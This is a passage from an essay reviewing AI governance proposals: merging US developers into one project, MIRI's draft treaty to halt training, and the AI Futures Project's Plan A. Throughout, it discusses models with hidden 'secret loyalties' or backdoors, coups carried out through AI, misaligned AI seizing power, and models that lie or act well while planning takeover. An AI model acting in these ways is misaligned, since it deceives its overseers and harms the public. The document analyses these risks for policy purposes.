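Rivals can attack private projects too. If China feared the work in an OpenAI data centre, private ownership would not make that work less threatening. The risk of preemption is therefore mainly an argument against racing, whoever owns the models. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that people often blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence, and critics of nationalization can make a similar mistake.

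State ownership would still matter. Merging the companies would look to Beijing like a bid for dominance. It would also put more of the work in fewer places, which, as Katzke and Futerman note, makes it easier to destroy in one strike. But a rival could monitor a single project more easily than the dozen or more American developers that Arnold counts, so it might make fewer mistakes about the project. A government could also more credibly promise to hold back a project it controlled than five private companies.

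Critics also fear that a military owner would build weapons first. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces want some of the hazardous capabilities that safety researchers want to keep out of AI systems. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence meant to provide a military advantage would have to pursue goals autonomously, which would also make it harder to control. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would encourage states to automate decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, and such automation might appeal most to a weaker country that feared it was falling behind.

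Tegmark pointed out that armies don't want weapons they can't control, so a military owner would have some reason to be careful. No direct evidence shows what a government project would build first. Private ownership wouldn't remove the danger, because a company can build the same weapons under contract, and the Commission wanted Congress to pay companies to race. Congress could reduce the pressure to build weapons first by putting a project under a civilian agency and funding safety research separately. But if the agency's stated purpose was to beat China, its managers would have the same reasons to hurry as a general.

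## December 2024 to 2025: one project or several

Two weeks after the Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published a Forethought research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), on whether merging the American developers would be a good idea. They compared a single project with several competing ones and found it very unclear which was better, but leaned against a single project because it would give a few people so much power.

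They use "centralizing" to mean either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They treat "Western" as roughly the same as American, and count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States. Davidson later added that development is centralized only if a single project does all the pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. Under that definition, development is still decentralized if a regulator approves every large training run but several companies carry them out. One reader thought rules that strict amounted to centralization anyway. Davidson kept the distinction because only a single project gives one organization sole control of the technology.

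### What a merger would change

| Issue | Effect of a single project | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less racing | Regulation might reduce it anyway, and competition can also improve safety |
| Racing with China | Unclear | The American lead might grow, but China might speed up too |
| Concentration of power | More concentration | The increase depends on the project's design, and on how concentrated power would be without it |
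| Security of model weights | Harder to steal, but more tempting | Nobody knows which effect is larger |

A single project would face no domestic competitors and so less pressure to hurry, although its own teams might still race each other. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because a merger would also remove companies' reasons to expose each other's unsafe systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

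The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead and make the race less intense. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the American project. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the race would intensify. One reader replied that China might react differently if the merger was meant to make AI safe, but one of the two thought this motive much less likely.

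A single project could have the government's best security and fewer separate systems to defend. But if three companies with 100 employees each became a government project with 1,000, foreign spies would have many more people to recruit. China might also conclude from the merger that AGI was decisive and try harder to steal it. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect centralization to help more against weaker thieves than against China.

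One reader argued for merging, using invented numbers. If spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model, but a 33 percent chance against each of three separate companies, they have a 70 percent chance of stealing at least one of the three companies' models. Each company would have to keep its risk to about 21 percent for the three together to be as safe as the single project. This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently and that all three models are equally worth stealing.

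One of the two researchers answered that the relevant question is whether several projects can be secure enough. This researcher expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to the second-highest of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps the highest. That would be a large undertaking, given the weaknesses Harris and Harris found in existing data centres.

### How a single project could lead to a coup

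Suppose five companies have models of similar quality, and one secretly trains its model to favour its own executives. Researchers at the other four have the skill to discover this and a commercial reason to publish it. If the companies merged into one project, hardly anyone outside it could discover and publish such a bias. Davidson and Hadshar call these hidden biases "secret loyalties". A model with one might give advice that subtly serves a small group, or contain a backdoor that lets the group take control of the system.

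Competition also forces companies to sell their best systems, because customers can go elsewhere. A single project could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for itself. Everyone else would then have weaker tools for research, business and politics, and for noticing what the project was doing. The project would also be closer to the government. The president's time is limited, so a single project would get much more of it than any of five companies would, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

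AI could also replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would stop a coup today. Forethought's later work on AI-enabled coups describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them, give AI systems secret loyalties, or keep exclusive access to capabilities such as hacking and military planning. A single project would make secret loyalties easier to hide and exclusive access easier to keep. Its close ties to the state could also make it easier to build AI that is openly loyal to the president.

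A coup could also lead to loss of control. One reader of the work on coups argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have people watch those systems during the coup. A misaligned AI might then take power for itself. Safety researchers who worry mainly about misalignment therefore also have a reason to prevent coups.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, the government could bar the project from lobbying and from investing in media companies, and could let many firms adapt its models and sell access to them. But they argue that such rules are less robust than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while companies must keep competing to survive. They had seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project once it became extremely powerful.

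Having several projects doesn't guarantee safety either. Fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. A merger could even spread power in one unusual case. If competing American companies would otherwise pull so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a slow single project might let China keep up. Davidson and Hadshar mention this case for completeness but give it little weight.

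### Why they leaned against it, and what could change the answer

Their judgment depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of a takeover by a fifth but, if humans keep control, raise the chance of a dictatorship from 5 to 10 percent. The table shows the chance of either disaster. The numbers are invented, and comparing them this way assumes both disasters are equally bad.

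| Takeover risk with several projects | Either disaster, several projects | Either disaster, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 22% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 46.0% |

With these numbers, the single project becomes the better choice when the takeover risk passes about 22 percent. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. One reader thought their whole conclusion depended on this estimate. One of the pair replied that centralization might still be a mistake even if the risk were much higher, because a faster race with China could raise it further. If a merger doesn't reduce the takeover risk at all, the table's last column gets worse in every row.

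They list other ways they could be wrong. The government might be able to secure one project but not five, and regulation might fail to ease the race within the US. China might have too few chips to respond to a merger. Someone might design a single project with checks that work. Despite their own leaning, they say anyone who is very confident that centralizing would be good should be less so.

Some people favour a single project because they think one is inevitable and that it is better to start designing a good one early. Davidson and Hadshar agree that if a single project is inevitable, it should be a good one, but they don't think it is inevitable. Rising costs may reduce the number of developers but still leave more than one. For example, if training an AGI cost $100 billion and AGI earned more than $200 billion, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. American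 competition law also discourages monopolies, and the government can get what it needs through defence contracts.

A harder problem is that a company whose AI improved itself might leave every competitor behind. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best model. (Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) This would limit the leader's advantage, but it would also give spies more places to steal dangerous weights from.

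They would rather improve both outcomes than push for one. A single project could be an accountable institution or an unchecked monopoly, and several companies could face excellent regulation or rules that waste time without preventing disasters. The difference between the good and bad versions seems larger to them than the difference between one project and several. They recommend work that helps either way, such as better security and methods for detecting secret loyalties. One reader supported this on practical grounds, arguing that a president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralize but would leave the details to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen. However, both good outcomes require a competent government, so if one is out of reach, the other may well be too.

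### Fewer projects, fewer chances to fail

One reader thought the note had missed an important argument for centralization. The reader compared each project to a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AGIs, where a single misaligned one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An aligned AGI built three months earlier might not be able to protect people, because they are easy to kill and threaten. If each project independently had a 5 percent chance of building a misaligned AGI, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent with three projects and 26 percent with six.

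This argument is separate from the one about racing, because it would hold even if nobody hurried. It is weaker if all the companies use similar methods, since their systems would then tend to succeed or fail together. It also concerns the number of dangerous systems rather than the number of organizations, so a government project that built six successive AGIs would run the risk six times. The reader recognized this and wanted a controlled process, in which researchers inspect each system and use the aligned ones to improve alignment before building another.

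Davidson replied that one good project might save the others. It could find and share a way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that standard training makes AI seek power, or show that safe development can be profitable. If five projects each had an independent 40 percent chance of solving alignment, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 1 percent chance that all five did. The case for several projects is therefore strong if one success is enough, and very weak if one failure is fatal. Davidson thought one success would usually be enough at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

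The reader doubted that companies would share such a valuable discovery. If somebody did find and share a general solution, the reader gave it a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The reader gave convincing evidence of misalignment a 30 percent chance of doing so, and better company safety practices 20 percent. Davidson expected strong evidence to change attitudes among engineers, executives and regulators. The heads of several competing companies did support a slowdown after the Hugging Face attack in 2026, which partly confirms this expectation, but their support didn't amount to an enforceable limit.

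Davidson had also hoped that customers would prefer aligned systems because they would benefit directly from using them. In 2025, the reader pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people, including the reader, had used them anyway because they were more capable. A model that was planning to seize power might also behave well in everyday use, so customers would have nothing to complain about. One of the two researchers agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers, and had become more worried about racing after other conversations. That researcher still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

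### Slower progress and careless leaders

John Wentworth thought centralization would probably slow AI down enormously, and that Davidson and Hadshar had overlooked this as its most important effect. They had treated slower progress mainly as a threat to the American lead, but he saw it as a benefit. He compared AI to nuclear fusion research, which in his view slowed to a crawl after supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding. He thought the Manhattan Project was a poor comparison because hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before it began.

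Others disagreed about the fusion example. One thought fusion had needed better magnets, electronics and materials, and that the field centralized because the problem was hard. Another answered that researchers could have tried ceramic superconductors in the 1990s and didn't because the field was centralized. It is unclear from the history how much of the delay came from centralization. Unlike AI, fusion also never had companies earning billions of dollars from early versions of the product.

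Another reader reached a similar forecast by thinking about management. The speed of research depends on thousands of decisions about hiring, data, failed training runs and which ideas to pursue. A badly run project with ten times the money could make less progress than a well-run company, and the best of several companies would probably be better managed than a single project. But a monopoly would have the companies' pooled chips, and it could free up money for development by charging much more for its models and paying researchers less.

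Even if Wentworth is right about speed, a slower project isn't necessarily safer. Bureaucracy could slow the safety team as much as everyone else, and if China didn't slow down too, the delay would use up the American lead. One of the two researchers called Wentworth's position reasonable but preferred to deliberately direct effort towards safety.

Some readers objected to the people who would run the project. One expected President Trump to appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and thought this outweighed every possible advantage. This is an argument only against starting a project under a particular government. But a project's founders can't choose its later leaders, so a design that depends on a careful president isn't safe for long.

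### A project that only does pre-training

Davidson and Hadshar also considered a compromise in which a single project would do all the pre-training, all the assessment of catastrophic risks, and any further training those tasks required. The law would forbid it to do anything else. More than five private companies would then adapt its models for particular uses, test those uses and sell access to customers.

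Only the project could train a more powerful base model, so American companies would not be racing at that stage. They would still compete on price and quality, so the public would get good access to AI. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its profits and best systems to influence elections.

But the project's permitted work could include building AI agents that do AI research, because such agents would help with pre-training. They could start an intelligence explosion inside the organization that outsiders would find hardest to inspect. A government could also change the restriction. Giving the companies models nearly as good as the project's best, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, would reduce this danger, but each company would then need strong security. More work would be needed to show that such limits could hold.

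### Safety features for a single project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse considered how to make a single project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She used interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to design a US government project with three priorities, though the abstract mentions four. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, keep open the option of abandoning rapid development, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She proposed seven features to put these priorities into practice.

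| Feature | How it would work | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report test results regularly, after large increases in computation, and when a listed capability appears | Leaders learn too late that a model is dangerous |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer pauses need senior approval | Loss of control during development |
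| Board oversight | Technical experts approve or reject major steps under powers granted by Congress | Pressure to hurry despite the risks |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks safety practices and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Managers who ignore or underestimate risks |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises | A race based on bad intelligence, or an attack by a rival |
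| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | A race that nobody can safely leave |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | An intelligence explosion that humans can't supervise |

The pause protocol borrows from Toyota, whose factory workers can stop the production line when they see a problem. An employee who suspected that a model was dangerous would contact one designated person, who would stop the training run. That person would avoid interacting with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If they couldn't resolve the matter, the board would decide. The protocol allows for some false alarms, or even sabotage by an employee, in exchange for a faster response.

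The project would also stop at fixed points, including before and after pre-training, before staff used a model internally, and before they gave it new permissions. At each stop, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Work could resume only if a supermajority of the board approved. This is much stricter than letting work continue until somebody proves it is dangerous.

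Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the geopolitics division from the people building AGI, so that nobody could exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. The division would prepare for a US pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempted coup inside the project. The verification laboratory could work with other countries, since everyone who signs a treaty needs a way to check that the others are complying. Similarly, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to detect underground nuclear explosions in 1988.

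These features mostly address the fear that a project would race ahead and lose control of its AI. They do much less about power concentration, which is Davidson and Hadshar's main fear and which Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves outside the scope of her work. Her board would judge technical safety and stay out of decisions about how to use AI. A model that perfectly obeyed a would-be dictator might pass a safety case designed to show that its operators could control it. Whistleblower protections and independent auditors could help if they also looked for secret loyalties. The plan for responding to an internal coup may include military intervention, but that would be little use if the president, who commands the military, were leading the coup.

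The features also rely on science that doesn't exist yet. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers may be able to train a very advanced model before they can write a convincing safety case for it. If so, a project that followed her rules would have to stop and wait for a breakthrough. A government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find that very hard to accept unless China agreed to wait too.

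## 2025 and 2026: an international halt or agreed slowdown

One camp thinks every frontier developer, whoever owns it, should stop now and wait for a breakthrough in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known statement of this view for Time in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. He said he hadn't signed the institute's letter because it asked for far too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions.

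Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He ruled out a government project as firmly as a private race. He reasoned that it hardly matters who owns a superintelligence if nobody can control it. Under the ban, states would shut down the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

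### MIRI's case against a national project

Two years later, Barnett and Scher put the argument in terms meant for national security officials. Besides private development, a US national project and a halt, they considered a future in which the great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage data centres, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They rated the risk of war in this future "high", the risks of loss of control and of a harmful regime becoming entrenched "mid", and the risk of misuse "low". By their ratings, this future is no worse than a US national project on any of the four risks and better on two.

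They list seven ways a national project could fail, roughly in the order it would meet them. China might overtake it. Terrorists might get hold of dangerous capabilities. Rivals might sabotage it or go to war. The project might run out of chips, or find that automated research doesn't speed up progress enough. It might build a misaligned AI. Even an aligned superintelligence might not defeat a nuclear-armed rival, for example because it couldn't prevent a retaliatory strike. Finally, someone might use the superintelligence to seize power, or leaders might fear this so much that they never use it.

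To succeed, the project has to avoid all seven dangers. If it had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, it would succeed 48 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance overall, it would need about 97 percent at every step. The odds of success differ from the odds of survival, because the project could fail without hurting anyone, for example by running out of chips. Private companies also face most of the same dangers, which is why Barnett and Scher reject a private race too.

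Barnett and Scher disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about how long safety work takes. He would save a lead of months for the middle of an intelligence explosion. They think the work may take decades and that developers need time to notice problems as well as solve them, so "racing sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". If they are right, the United States could not plausibly gain a long enough lead.

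Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in a national project, since a government could stop a single developer more easily than five. They would like such a project to look for evidence that its own strategy is too dangerous, and then switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt. One such piece of evidence would be that researchers can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, because they then probably can't give it more complicated safety properties either. But the project's leaders would have to give up their power to switch, and Barnett and Scher leave open who could make them.

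### A draft treaty

In November 2025, members of the same MIRI team published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, would justify a halt, since nuclear power regulators take strict measures against much smaller risks. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would probably need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

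The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and press everyone else to join. The treaty would limit the number of calculations used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It would measure clusters of chips in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The last column of the table is based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of how fast 16 H100s could work.

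| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques | One week to two years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

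The upper limit is the one MAGIC proposed in 2023. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The treaty would also allow exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the coalition. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan makes most of them but could not easily sign the treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's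 principles, as it has with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

None of this requires nationalization. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, and owners of small clusters might have to move their chips but could keep using them remotely. But shareholders would lose most of their say over how their property is used. For example, a Chinese inspector could veto a medium-sized training run by an American company.

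### Why the treaty also bans research

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limits on computation, as they would weaken MAGIC's. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Today, 16 H100 chips would need two years to train a model at the upper limit. If the trend continued, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days two years from now, and in 9 days four years from now. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

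The treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose projects resemble banned ones. Anyone who reported a secret project could claim asylum abroad with their family.

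The treaty's restrictions on research are the part that most resembles a police measure, and the hardest to check. A few researchers with a new idea are harder to detect than a hidden data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues admit that a small group working on a different kind of AI might escape notice, and that the treaty would be at risk of failing if a new method needed far less computing power than current ones.

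### Breaches and costs

A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request an inspection, with access within 24 hours. Punishments would begin with closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of chips. As a last resort, any member could take what the treaty calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

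The draft has a weakness in the cases that matter most, because inspections and punishments need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China. If American spies found a suspicious site near Chengdu, China could refuse to approve an inspection and then refuse to find itself in breach. Washington would learn something from the refusal, but could then respond only with its own sanctions or an attack. Letting a state request an inspection that the accused could not veto would partly fix this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, lets its council stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

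Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and ending the American lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets and could expose secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse its new power to track chips and researchers. They reply that if a company builds an aligned superintelligence instead, perhaps one to ten people will control it, under far fewer restraints than a treaty would provide. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it isn't, governments will have built the surveillance to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

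They also accept that the political will for a full treaty doesn't exist, so they describe stages that begin with transparency and trust-building measures. They don't promise that a treaty would last. Leaders might decide that a rival's secret project had become more dangerous than breaking the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### A wider public campaign

By then, support for a halt extended beyond MIRI's small circle. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably and strong public support for doing so. Hundreds of public figures signed at the start, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist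 Steve Bannon.

The statement was brief enough that people with little else in common could sign it. It applies to governments as well as companies, so a national project aimed at superintelligence would violate it, while one that stopped at AGI might not. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or what should happen to a country that went ahead without one. The MIRI treaty covers both points, and it is hard to imagine all the same people signing it.

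*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the London campaign group ControlAI, had already proposed that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions, including a joint laboratory, and only afterwards develop transformative AI under human control. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had co-written the MAGIC proposal. The group mostly lobbies legislators, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

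PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies more on volunteers and street protests. It wants a treaty and an international agency to stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Neither group objects to public ownership in principle, and a joint laboratory could follow a halt. Barnett and Scher mention a CERN-like project as one way the world might cautiously resume development, but they and both groups oppose starting a joint laboratory now.

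### Plan A

The AI Futures Project had similar fears but reached a different answer. On 9 July 2026, it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation written as a story. The announcement calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". The team has kept changing it, and a column by the Japanese company Timewell (2026) notes corrections as late as 23 September, so some of the plan's numbers may have changed.

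In the story, a series of alarming AI systems convinces Washington in the late 2020s that it is losing control. Its analysts insist that China would exploit any American pause, so the president offers Beijing a joint deal. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team thinks China might accept because its leaders have many of the same worries and, since they are behind, an enforced tie would suit them. Alexander helped write parts of the scenario but gives his own opinions of it.

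Under the deal, each country would regulate its own AI companies and could check what the others were doing. The companies would stay separate, and Rodriguez and Cox stress that there would be no global regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only in monitored data centres and only up to a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same rate. This would keep the competition that Davidson and Hadshar valued as a check on power, while removing most of the reward for cutting corners on safety.

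Developers would have to publish their research ideas, and people all over the world could use the resulting models, which would make it harder for a group inside one company to keep the best AI for itself. The plan is also meant to keep progress reversible, partly by leaving new data centres vulnerable to destruction if the deal breaks down.

Around the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop raising the limit on AI capabilities, holding it at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment in sealed data centres, monitored by other companies' AI. Once people were confident that the systems were aligned, around 2040, they would give the systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders kept control of ordinary policy. A president who attempted a coup would then no longer control the missiles. This would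 restrain the head of government, a problem that defenders of a national project have struggled with, but only if the alignment research had succeeded.

### What 1.5 percent of the chips could do

The two governments would have to find the existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators could trace many of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports the team's estimate that they would find 98.5 percent, so a government that cheated as much as it could would keep 1.5 percent hidden. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of chips are in large, declarable data centres. They also estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would raise the price of each new data centre by perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent.

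The declared chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1. But the hidden ones would become more useful as algorithms improved. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, the hidden chips can match what all the declared chips could do on the first day of the deal after

*t* = ln(66) / ln(*g*) years.

The table gives the result for several rates of improvement and for smaller and larger hidden shares, assuming that the hidden stock never grows.

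| Yearly gain in efficiency | 1% hidden | 1.5% hidden | 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 6.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 11.3 years | 10.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 1.2 times | 25.2 years | 23.0 years | 16.1 years |

According to Alexander, the team calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In the rough calculation here, that timeline corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times a year, half the recent rate, though the team's estimate comes from a separate, more detailed model. The table also suggests that effort is better directed at slowing efficiency gains than at reducing the hidden share. Slowing the gain from 3 times a year to 1.5 adds more than six years at a 1.5 percent hidden share, while cutting the hidden share from 5 percent to 1 percent at the fastest rate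 adds only a year and a half.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to Plan A's openness, arguing that published research would probably lead to an algorithm so efficient that limits on data centres would no longer matter. The reader wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, watched by officials from both countries. Others pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of that progress depends on experiments that need large amounts of computing power.

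One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims, but was open to restrictions if there was political will for them. Another reader pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, and neither could trust the deal any longer.

Hidden chips are a more serious threat to a halt than to Plan A. Suppose a country with two million H100s hides 1.5 percent of them, or 30,000. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, these could complete a training run at the treaty's upper limit in about nine hours. Under Plan A, the open companies keep advancing, so a secret project with so few chips falls further behind them, whereas under a halt it is the only one advancing. MIRI's treaty therefore depends heavily on its research ban and on whistleblowers.

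### Stop, or advance and then pause

Plan A puts the chance that governments do something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if they do. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids catastrophe.

| Question | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What may developers build at first? | Small models and approved narrow systems | More capable general models, up to a shared ceiling |
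| When does progress stop? | At once | At the level of top human experts, around the mid-2030s |
| Who does the alignment research? | Mostly people | Mostly AI |
| What happens to research? | A ban on work that makes general AI more capable | Publication, with some limits on algorithmic progress |
| When does development resume? | After strong evidence of safety, perhaps decades later | When alignment is solved, around 2040 in the story |

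Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. One is that deals collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran within three years. Another reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, which makes cheating easier. A third is that every year of delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

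How much this matters depends on the risk of the alternative. Suppose that Plan A's 15 percent figure is right, that a halt lasting 30 years would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent, and that a halt that collapsed would lead back to a race with a 50 percent risk. The halt is then safer than Plan A only if it has at least a 78 percent chance of lasting, or a chance of collapse below about 0.8 percent a year. Few arms agreements have been that reliable. But if Plan A's risk were 40 percent, the halt would be safer even with a 4 percent chance of collapse every year.

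MIRI's researchers would expect something closer to the second figure, or worse. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can do the alignment research for us. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and systems capable enough to solve it may already be dangerous. According to Plan A, expert-level AI is weak enough to contain and strong enough to be useful, but nobody has tested whether such a level exists.

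The two groups disagree less than the table suggests. Plan A includes a longer halt, Plan S, as an alternative, and one of its authors told readers that it "might even be better than Plan A". One contributor to the project prefers either Plan S or a variant that lets algorithms improve slowly while governments restrict the chip supply, which might provide 15 to 30 years. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what people would do with the time. One reader hoped to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could solve alignment. The author replied that a change on that scale was almost impossible within 30 years.

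### Objections to any deal

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that it would delay new medicine and wealth. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models running and allow narrow medical systems, but they don't claim that these would replace what more capable AI could do. Alexander thinks Plan A largely avoids this tradeoff. In its scenario, expert-level AI cures cancer by about 2035 and the economy sometimes more than doubles in a year. These are the most speculative numbers in the plan, and he admits that he is wrong about everything if AI was only going to produce a few clever inventions in the 2040s.

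Plan A requires less control over individual researchers than MIRI's treaty, but it still requires extensive inspection. Foreign auditors would enter data centres and chip factories, and governments would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that every party could watch. Alexander argues for hurrying partly on grounds of liberty, because the longer a deal lasts, the more intrusive its enforcement has to become.

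Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspectors' ability to see a data centre doesn't give governments a reason to agree. He also objects to leaving data centres deliberately vulnerable. A country can keep nuclear missiles on submarines and answer an attack later, but it can't do that with a data centre, so during a false alarm it might seize or destroy its rival's chips before losing its own. He adds that the plan treats the countries hosting this infrastructure as convenient locations rather than as states with their own interests.

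Friedman would start with smaller steps: advance notice of certain activities, managed visits to civilian data centres, shared tests for particular dangerous abilities, and crisis hotlines. The US–China agreement on an incident hotline suggests that this kind of cooperation is possible. None of these steps would slow either country's AI development, but the staged version of MIRI's treaty begins with similar measures.

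Kokotajlo has since argued that the United States should regulate its own companies first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt without China would gain only about six months. If so, domestic rules can't replace a deal, but they could make one easier to reach. The United States can't credibly promise China that American companies will stay under a ceiling while it has no inspectors in their data centres and no legal power to stop a training run. Congress could provide both without China's agreement.

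## 2026: safety researchers and US government pressure on AI companies

The US government put heavy pressure on AI companies in 2026, but seldom to make them slow down. The first clash began because Anthropic would not let the military use its model for everything the law allowed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

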